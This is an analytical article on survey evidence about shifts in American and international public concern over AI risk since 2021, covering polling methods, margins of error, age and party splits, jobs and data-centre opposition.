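# Causes of shifts in public concern about AI risk

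## What concern about AI risk means and how its causes can be tested

Public concern about AI risk is the worry that people express about artificial intelligence (AI), either in general or about a particular harm. Most of the good data come from surveys in the United States, where concern rose sharply in 2023, stayed high, and grew more intense in 2026. Government attention, by contrast, had fallen by early 2025 and returned in 2026. Observers have offered many explanations, from rising electricity bills to public warnings by employees of AI companies. It is hard to choose between them, partly because so much changed in the same few years and partly because surveys measure several different things that journalists tend to call by one name.

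### Concern, salience, belief and policy support

Concern means how worried people say they are about AI or a particular harm from it. Salience means how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Believing that a harm is likely, or supporting a policy against it, is different from being worried about it.

Worrying about a risk is different from thinking it likely. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% answered "very" and 35% "somewhat". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an analysis for the online publication Our World in Data, interprets the total of 73% as the share who believe that such a risk exists. That may be so, but people also worry about things they consider improbable, which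 is why they insure their houses against fire. Far fewer people call the outcome likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, which the magazine The Argument reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI. The two polls differ in date and population, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points.

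The Argument's poll shows that voters can believe in a risk without it being salient to them. Only 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's political data director, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. However, the headline's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who can name only two issues may leave out one that matters a good deal to them.

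People can support a policy without considering the issue among the most important in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86% of adults in a Quinnipiac poll of late September supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. Two weeks later, in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. More people supported safety standards than worried about human survival (73% in Quinnipiac's polling that month), so some must want the standards for other reasons.

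Few survey questions about AI deal with behaviour, so a rise in stated concern is weak evidence about how people will act. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, classified the questions in 189 public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023. It found that 88% dealt with what people think or know about AI, 4% with their emotions and 7% with their behaviour.

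### Which risks, and whose concern

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Everyday harms are those that people can already experience, such as job loss, higher power bills, fraud and harm to children. When a survey asks about "AI" in general, each respondent decides which of these to think about, and researchers can't tell from the answers which one they chose. This matters for explaining what causes concern, because a higher electricity bill could easily make someone more negative about AI but gives them no information about extinction.

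Political concern is the worry and attention of legislators, officials and their staff. It needs to be measured separately, and polls that seem to measure it often measure something else. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, found in April that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Those figures describe what staff believed about voters, and the staff themselves may have been more or less worried. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) measured voters' views of politicians instead, and most said that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

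Americans also don't see AI as either party's issue. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked American adults in October which party they trusted more on each of thirteen issues. On AI, 49% chose neither, a larger share than on any other issue, while 26% chose Democrats and 19% chose Republicans.

### How samples and wording change the numbers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is made up of people who chose to sign up, and the pollster adjusts the results to resemble the population. Opt-in panels are cheaper and far more common in this field. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of 112 studies used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

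Opt-in polls and polls of randomly sampled people can give very different results. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center (2024) asked the same question, in the same words and format, of 5,140 adults on its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Roser reports that the figure was 3%, a gap that wording cannot explain. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* notes that young people in Pew's sample also held less conservative views on abortion than those in the opt-in poll. The Holocaust question is close to a worst case, however, because a few careless respondents in a hundred can multiply the apparent share holding a rare belief while barely changing the share for an answer that half the population gives. Opt-in results on unusual beliefs about AI therefore deserve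 more suspicion than those on general unease.

Wording affects results even in good samples, and the middle answer matters most. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, but 37% chose the middle option. In a British survey by the Office for National Statistics, which Dreksler and colleagues use as a warning, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and the largest group, 43%, thought risks and benefits were equal. Roser compared five American probability surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive answers in every one. American opinion therefore clearly leans negative, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

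Salience is at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. In the AP-NORC survey, 35% of respondents named AI as an issue, compared with 6% in The Argument's poll, mainly because they could name many issues in the first and only two in the second. Drew Altman, writing for the health research organisation KFF, similarly says in *Are Health Care Costs THE Top Issue for Voters?* (2026) that whether medical costs rank as the top worry depends on the poll and the question.

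Changes in polling method can also create a false trend. The polling company YouGov changed its question on the most important issue in June 2025, according to *Most important issues facing the US*. Respondents used to rate each issue and then break ties, but now they choose from a full list. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos series moved from telephone interviews to online questionnaires, and the pollsters warn that differences from earlier results may reflect the move. Comparing figures from different pollsters is even riskier. Weekend Reading's *Why Polling Is Opinion Journalism, In One Chart* created a convincing but false shift in opinion by taking two surveys of the 2024 presidential race from almost the same weeks and labelling one "April" and the other "September".

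### When a change between two polls may be chance

Even with identical questions and methods, two samples will differ by luck. The usual margin of error describes a single result. For a poll of 1,000 people in which half give a certain answer, it is about 3.1 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. A change between two polls contains the luck of both, so its margin is wider:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

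Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who gave the answer in each poll, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. With 1,000 people in each poll and shares near 50%, each fraction is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. Their sum is 0.0005, its square root is about 0.0224, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 54% is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance.

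Real surveys usually have a larger margin of error than this formula gives. Pollsters give extra weight to the kinds of people who are hard to reach, and the weighting adds variability, which is measured by the "design effect". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 and a margin of 3.5 points for a survey of 1,330 adults. Without the weighting, the margin would have been 2.7 points. The correction is to multiply the formula's margin by the square root of the design effect, here about 1.3, which raises the 4.4 points to 5.7.

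Small groups have much wider margins of error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* puts the margin at 8 points for a group of 160 people, so the margin for a change in such a group between two polls is about 11 points. The guide warns against reading much into any two surveys, but says that a series of surveys moving steadily in one direction can establish a trend, even when each change is within the margin.

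All of this covers only random sampling error. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) because, on its own, it leaves out the other ways a poll can go wrong. A sample of 10,000 people has a small margin of error even if it is biased.

### The candidate causes

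Some proposed causes lie in people's own lives. People have encountered AI at work, in their power bills or on their children's phones, and many distrust the companies and institutions in charge of it. Other proposed causes lie in what people hear. News organisations may have covered AI more or differently, employees of AI companies have issued warnings, alarming incidents have come to light, and advocacy groups have run campaigns. Others are political. AI companies and their opponents lobby legislators and spend money on elections. Experts and interest groups choose how to present the risk to policymakers, and voters and politicians may influence each other.

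Political scientists have names for several of the mechanisms that can shift public concern. Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, which can change how people judge it. For example, a report on a new data centre might emphasise construction jobs or electricity prices. Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on which issues people think are important. A party cue is a position taken by a party's leaders that its supporters then adopt. These mechanisms produce different patterns of opinion. Under agenda-setting, people should consider an issue more important as coverage of it increases, whatever the tone. Framing should change people's judgements even when the amount of coverage stays the same. Party cues should shift the views of one party's supporters after its leaders have spoken, while the other party's supporters keep their views or move the opposite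 way.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A trend is the weakest basis for a causal claim, because anything else that grew over the same years will fit it. AI use, AI coverage, data-centre construction and lobbying all expanded while concern was rising. Trends are more useful for ruling causes out, since a campaign that began in 2025, for example, cannot have produced a rise in 2023.

Comparing groups narrows the possible causes somewhat. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. That pattern would fit people taking cues from their party, but Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education, work and the news they follow. The gap also depends on the question. In Pew's survey three months earlier, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans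 were more concerned than excited. Group comparisons also don't show the direction of influence. If heavy readers of AI news are more worried, the news may have worried them, or worried people may seek it out.

A before-and-after comparison asks the public the same question on either side of an event, without a comparison group that missed the event. It can detect a change in opinion but may not identify the cause, as American polling on guns shows. According to Gallup (2022), 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote in June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. Four months later the figure had fallen by 17 points, far more than chance would explain, while a five-point fall for the economy over the same months was not statistically significant. But Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, so the comparison cannot separate the law's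 effect from ordinary forgetting. Such comparisons are most convincing when the interval is short, little else happened in it, and earlier polls had been flat.

In a survey experiment, researchers show different material to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. Because the groups differ only by chance before they see the material, a difference larger than the sampling error is probably due to the material. The margin of error is calculated with the same formula as for two polls. With 1,000 people in each group, an effect under about 4.4 points may be chance, and reducing that margin to 2 points requires about 4,800 people per group. However, the setting is artificial. Participants read a text they might otherwise have scrolled past, hear no opposing arguments, and usually answer within minutes.

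Field experiments use random assignment in everyday life, for example by sending canvassers or advertisements to some households and not others. People can ignore the message, so the results come closer to what a real campaign would achieve. But these experiments are expensive, the effects are often too small to detect, and the results are tied to one place and time. Experimenters can't randomly assign a national event such as a famous scientist's resignation, so before-and-after comparisons may be the best evidence available for causes of that kind.

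An experiment can also show that a message works without explaining a trend that lasted years. Suppose that one news report raises concern by 4 points and that half of the remaining effect disappears each month. After six months, less than a tenth of a point is left. If people instead see a new report with the same effect every month, concern reaches 7.5 points above its starting level after the fourth report, then levels off just below 8. Steady exposure to messages with short-lived effects therefore produces a quick rise followed by a plateau. A rise that continues for years requires either lasting effects or growing exposure. To estimate how much a message contributed to the national trend, researchers would need to know how quickly its effect fades, how many people saw it and how often. Experiments can also understate the influence of earlier news. By 2026, even the comparison group had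 lived through years of news about AI, so one more article may add little concern even if earlier articles added a great deal.

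## How public concern has changed since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked American adults almost the same question six times since November 2021: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The percentages below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the survey dates come from Pew's full results (Pew Research Center, 2026). The four columns on the right break down the "more concerned" answer by age.

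| Survey dates | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
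| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points. That share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest rise, from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, may be due to chance. Pew surveyed about 5,000 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, and with samples of that size, chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes larger than about 2.3 points.

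In its first survey, in 2021, Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while in later surveys it asked simply about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording may have hidden a small change in concern between 2021 and 2022. It can't explain the jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, because Pew used the same wording both times.

Few of the people behind the jump can have been enthusiasts who turned against AI, because the share who were more excited fell by only 5 points, while the share with mixed feelings fell by 10. Net figures don't show how individuals' views changed, but the simplest reading is that many people with mixed feelings became more concerned than excited.

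### Young adults and their elders

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in 2023. Since then the age groups have moved in different directions, and the total has stayed steady partly because those changes offset each other. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The other two groups changed by 3 points or less. Adults under 30 were 17 points less likely than the 50-to-64 group to be concerned in 2023, and 8 points more likely in 2026.

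New people entering the age group could explain part of the rise among the young, but many young adults must also have changed their minds. Only a quarter of those aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were under 18 in 2023. For the total to reach 55% with everyone else still at the 2023 average of 42%, 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited.

Other polls confirm the change among young adults. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 believed AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The share who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults had also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. Unfamiliarity is unlikely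 to explain the change, because younger people use AI more. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

The decline among people aged 50 to 64 is less certain. McClain and Park don't discuss it, although it is almost as large as the rise they wrote about. It continued through three successive surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but other pollsters have not found the same decline. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 75% in 2025 to 84% in 2026. But people may feel calmer about AI in their daily lives while expecting it to eliminate jobs.

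Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but Pew Research Center (2025) found equal concern in both parties in 2025, and by 2026 Democrats were more concerned.

### Questions that moved and questions that did not

Pew's question is about a general feeling. Several other survey series cover what people expect AI to do or whom they trust with it, and answers in most of them have become more negative since 2024 or 2025. The table includes figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which interviews random samples by telephone, and from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of a randomly recruited panel.

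| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (Aug 2024) | 71% (Jun 2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 62% (2024) | 67% (Feb 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
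| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (Apr 2025) | 70% (Mar 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (employed adults) | 21% (Apr 2025) | 30% (Mar 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
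| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (Jun–Jul 2026) |

The trend in Gallup's figures depends heavily on the starting year. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. The share was lower in the next two years, then rose to 39% in 2026, which is a surge from 2025 but almost no change from 2023. Trust in businesses fell in 2026 but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

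Expectations about jobs changed the most. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of people who expected fewer job opportunities rose 14 points in less than a year. Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025. The share of people who said AI affected their lives "a lot" was 21% in both 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points, while the share without an opinion fell 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell 4. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

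The Annenberg surveys are better suited to detecting change over a short period because 1,241 people took part in both. Comparing each person's answers four months apart removes most of the random variation that comes from drawing two separate samples. On average, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. A large increase in general pessimism between late winter and early summer of 2026 is therefore very unlikely. Yet the same people's opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, so opinion on a specific issue can change quickly while the overall judgement of AI changes little.

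There is less evidence of a change in concern about the speed of AI development. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found in a Pew survey that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in late September, from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. The two figures are not comparable, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while the answers Labow reported left only a few per cent for people with no view. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), based on Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults, found that more people were worried about the pace.

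Worry about AI in 2026 extended beyond employment. The October survey also found sharp rises in the shares of Americans who expected AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years, and Park attributed both rises mainly to young adults. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, reported that people were especially wary of AI's effects on news and human relationships.

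Evidence of change is weakest for existential risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. The questions that Quinnipiac repeated between April 2025 and March 2026 did not include this one, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

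### Other countries

Nervousness about AI jumped internationally at about the same time as concern in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes results from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Across the countries in each survey, the share of people who said that AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then levelled off at 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Pew's results follow a similar pattern. Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys, which could explain some of the 13-point rise, but probably not most of it.

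Optimism grew as well. The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, it rose over the same period by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and excitement rose by 2. People can be nervous about AI and still expect it to be useful, and both views can become more common in a country at the same time.

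Americans are unusually negative about AI compared with people in other countries. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the United States stood out for its scepticism in Pew's polling of 25 countries, with nearly half of adults more worried than excited. In the Ipsos data, 33% of Americans expected AI to make their own jobs better, compared with 40% across all countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. The Ipsos figures end in April 2025, so they can't show whether opinion in other countries changed as it did in the United States over the following year.

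### What the timing rules in and out

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI familiar to a mass audience, on 30 November 2022, twelve days before Pew began its December survey. Concern then stood at 38%, practically unchanged from 2021. So the release did not alarm the public immediately, and whatever raised concern came in the roughly seven and a half months between that survey and Pew's summer 2023 survey.

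Several developments in those months may have contributed to the rise. ChatGPT spread, and in March 2023 OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4. The same month, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, researchers and company executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. News coverage surged throughout. Pew polled once before these developments and once after, so its data cannot show how much each contributed to the 14-point rise.

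Monthly polls would help establish the order of events. If concern had already risen by February, for example, the letters could not have started the rise. But even with monthly data, there may be no clear way to divide the rise among its causes, because they reinforced one another. Journalists covered the letters heavily partly because ChatGPT had already made AI a big story, and the letters then gave them more to write about.

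The timing rules out some explanations for the rise in concern in 2023. Later events, such as the fights over data centres in 2025 and 2026 or the AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections, could not have contributed. Slow-moving causes also fit poorly. Decades of growing distrust of large companies may have made people quicker to worry, but that distrust alone would have produced a gradual rise. Nervousness also rose across the Ipsos countries, so American party politics can explain only a small part of the increase.

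Direct experience of chatbots is also unlikely to explain much of the 2023 rise in concern. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. Use alone could have produced the 14-point rise only if nearly four-fifths of those users had become more concerned than excited because of it. The rise was also slightly larger among people over 50, who use chatbots least. By 2026 the share using ChatGPT had reached 44%, on a slightly different question, but overall concern had not changed. People could still have been reacting to what they heard about ChatGPT rather than to using it.

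Concern may have plateaued after 2023 because the events of that year changed people's minds permanently. It may instead have been sustained by a steady flow of news stories, each with a short-lived effect, in which case it should fall if coverage stops. Pew's yearly totals are consistent with both explanations.

Concern among young adults rose at a different time and probably for a different reason. It dipped slightly in 2024 and then rose by 16 points in two years, while the national figure barely moved. A cause that reached all Americans equally would produce that pattern only if young people were especially sensitive to it. Worry about work is one possible cause. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 69% to 72%. But young people who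 had become more negative about AI for some other reason might also have become more pessimistic about jobs.

### More people, stronger worry or higher salience in 2026

When commentators say that concern grew in 2026, they may mean that more people were worried, that worried people felt more strongly, or that the issue became more salient. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

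On Pew's main question, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026. Over nearly the same year, Gallup found an 8-point rise in the share who thought AI did more harm than good. In 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited but only 31% thought AI did more harm than good, so at least 19% were concerned but did not think it did more harm than good. A year later, the gap between the two figures had narrowed to 13 points. Some people who were already uneasy seem to have come to a harsher conclusion. Pew's question could not detect this change because they had already chosen its most negative answer. This explanation is plausible but unmeasured, because the comparison uses two different samples.

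That hardening seems to have happened mostly before the spring of 2026. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% in March. Annenberg's respondents could call the expected impact of AI "very negative", a closer measure of strength of feeling, and 22% did so in late winter and 21% in early summer. Pew's October survey then found that opinion had worsened on several topics, so opinion may have shifted again late in the year, or worry may have spread to subjects that Annenberg's general question does not cover.

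Salience is even harder to track. The AP-NORC poll and The Argument's poll each measured it only once. Annenberg asked in both of its surveys how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, but this measures attention rather than importance. The share answering at least a moderate amount was 78% in late winter and 76% in early summer. If attention surged in 2026, it probably did so after mid-July, closer to the widely reported warnings that September.

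## Everyday experience, local costs and distrust of institutions

The most direct explanation for concern about AI is that people are reacting to how it affects them. If so, the people it affects most, whether at work or through a nearby data centre, should be the most worried, and concern should rise as AI reaches more people. But using AI could also reduce concern, because people often fear a new technology less once they have tried it.

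### Whether using AI reassures people

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of online surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University, covers both people's use of AI and their feelings about it. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% by the summer of 2026. Over the same period, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Half of Americans were worried about it in 2026, including 48% of those who used it every day. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried.

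Worry is not much rarer among daily users, and anger has not declined as use has spread, so familiarity does not simply reassure people. The figures also don't show that using AI made people angry, because the newly angry could be new users, long-standing users or people who avoid AI altogether. In addition, the Monitor recruits from an opt-in panel and counts anyone who has ever tried a tool as having used AI.

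A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a much larger difference between users and non-users. The table, drawn from the survey's full results, shows answers from June and July 2026, grouped by how often respondents had used AI in the past month. "Light" means a few times at most, and "heavy" means many times or almost every day.

| AI use in past month | AI will be bad for the US | Bad for jobs | Bad for privacy | Oppose a local data centre |
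|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 59% | 69% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 57% | 69% | 60% |

Heavy users were far less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the difference in expected harm to the country remains after controlling for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the analysts controlled for use.

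Comparing users with non-users can't show whether using AI changes people's views of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to take it up and people who dislike it may stop. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54%. Disappointed users who stopped using AI may explain both increases, though the second could be due to chance because the group of non-users is so small. Some people also use AI for reasons other than enthusiasm, since 31% of employed people in the Monitor's survey said their job required it.

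By a rough calculation, reassurance from use could explain only a small fall in negative views. If use caused the whole difference in Annenberg's data, a non-user who became a light user would be 14 points less likely to be negative, and one who became a heavy user 25 points less likely. The 22-point increase in use that the Monitor recorded would then have reduced the national share of negative answers by between 3 and 5.5 points. But Pew's measure of concern was flat over roughly the same period, and Gallup's measure of perceived harm rose in 2026. Either use reassures people much less than the comparison suggests, or something else alarmed them enough to cancel the effect.

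Studies that follow the same people are better suited to the question, but the available ones are small or measure something slightly different. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) assigned some participants to use a chatbot regularly and compared them with a group who continued as before. The assigned users' satisfaction with AI rose by 11 percentage points more, and their attachment to it rose by 33 points more. However, someone can be fond of a chatbot and still expect AI to eliminate jobs. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes weakened. If that is typical, long use makes people more indifferent to AI. But the study had no comparison group, and 114 people are too few to represent the public.

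Many people also feel enthusiasm and worry at once. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

### Jobs

Evidence of job losses from AI was limited in mid-2026. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) describes data from a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, covering the payrolls of 4.6 million American workers. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Across all ages, exposed jobs had declined by only 0.2% in a year, while the least exposed had grown by 0.1%. Unemployment was steady at 4.3%. Platformer notes that companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because investors like that explanation.

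The pattern by age seems to match the rise in concern among young adults, but their answers about their own jobs fit less well. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 29% of adults under 30 worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49, a difference too large to be chance. Yet young adults were the most pessimistic about national employment. One possible reason is that the question was about losing work, while many young people may be more afraid of not finding it.

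People had become pessimistic about jobs well before 2026. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues report a preregistered experiment, whose plan they published before collecting the data. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy). They first tested what people knew, paying a small amount for a correct answer, and then asked how people expected AI and industrial robots to affect employment.

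Few respondents knew much about robots or AI. Only about 12% guessed the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. When asked whether chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by following a fixed set of rules or by copying the human brain, 24% correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so many people must have had a wrong idea rather than none. Even so, about 66% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 24% thought it would increase it.

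The researchers then randomly divided respondents into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, and the fourth read nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue. Afterwards they said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three online petitions, each matching one of the statements.

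| Compared with reading nothing | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Mention job losses as a reason | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | no significant effect |

Among respondents shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention the most but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. Willingness was also a weak guide to action, since about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign and only about 3% did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents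 again roughly two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

The pessimistic statement made people more inclined to want government action, but no statement significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. This suggests that they were thinking about the country's workers in general. The experiment can't show what direct experience would do, because participants read about the economy rather than encountering AI in their own work. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and co-authors that came closer to direct experience. Workers watched videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation, and this changed their support for taxing automation and regulating AI.

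Worry about one's own job and worry about society don't always go together. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 6,224 people, found that those who valued work mainly for the pay were the most anxious about AI's effects on society. Those who worked for status were more concerned about their own jobs and less concerned about everyone else. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) also reports that 57% of adults called AI bad for society in October, while 49% called it bad for them personally. If personal harm were the main cause of concern, at least as many people should call AI bad for them personally as call it bad for society.

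### Data centres in the neighbourhood

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, can cause problems for people who never use AI. They may make noise and add to demand for land and electricity. Opposition to data centres has grown faster than almost any other negative opinion about AI.

Public opinion had turned against data centres before February and March 2026, when much of the polling that drew attention to the change took place. The polling firm Change Research (2026) found that in March 2025, 51% of voters supported building data centres in their local area and 26% opposed it. By December, 36% supported it and 52% opposed it, and in April 2026 about a quarter supported it and 65% opposed it. A poll for the energy publication Heatmap, which Common Dreams reported, found that opposition rose from 42% to 75% in a year.

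Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area in March 2026. An Annenberg survey at about the same time found 49% opposed, but 30% of its respondents chose "neither". Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, so the two surveys probably agree. Gallup modelled its question on one about local nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed in the same survey. Opposition to nuclear plants on that question has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking it in 2001.

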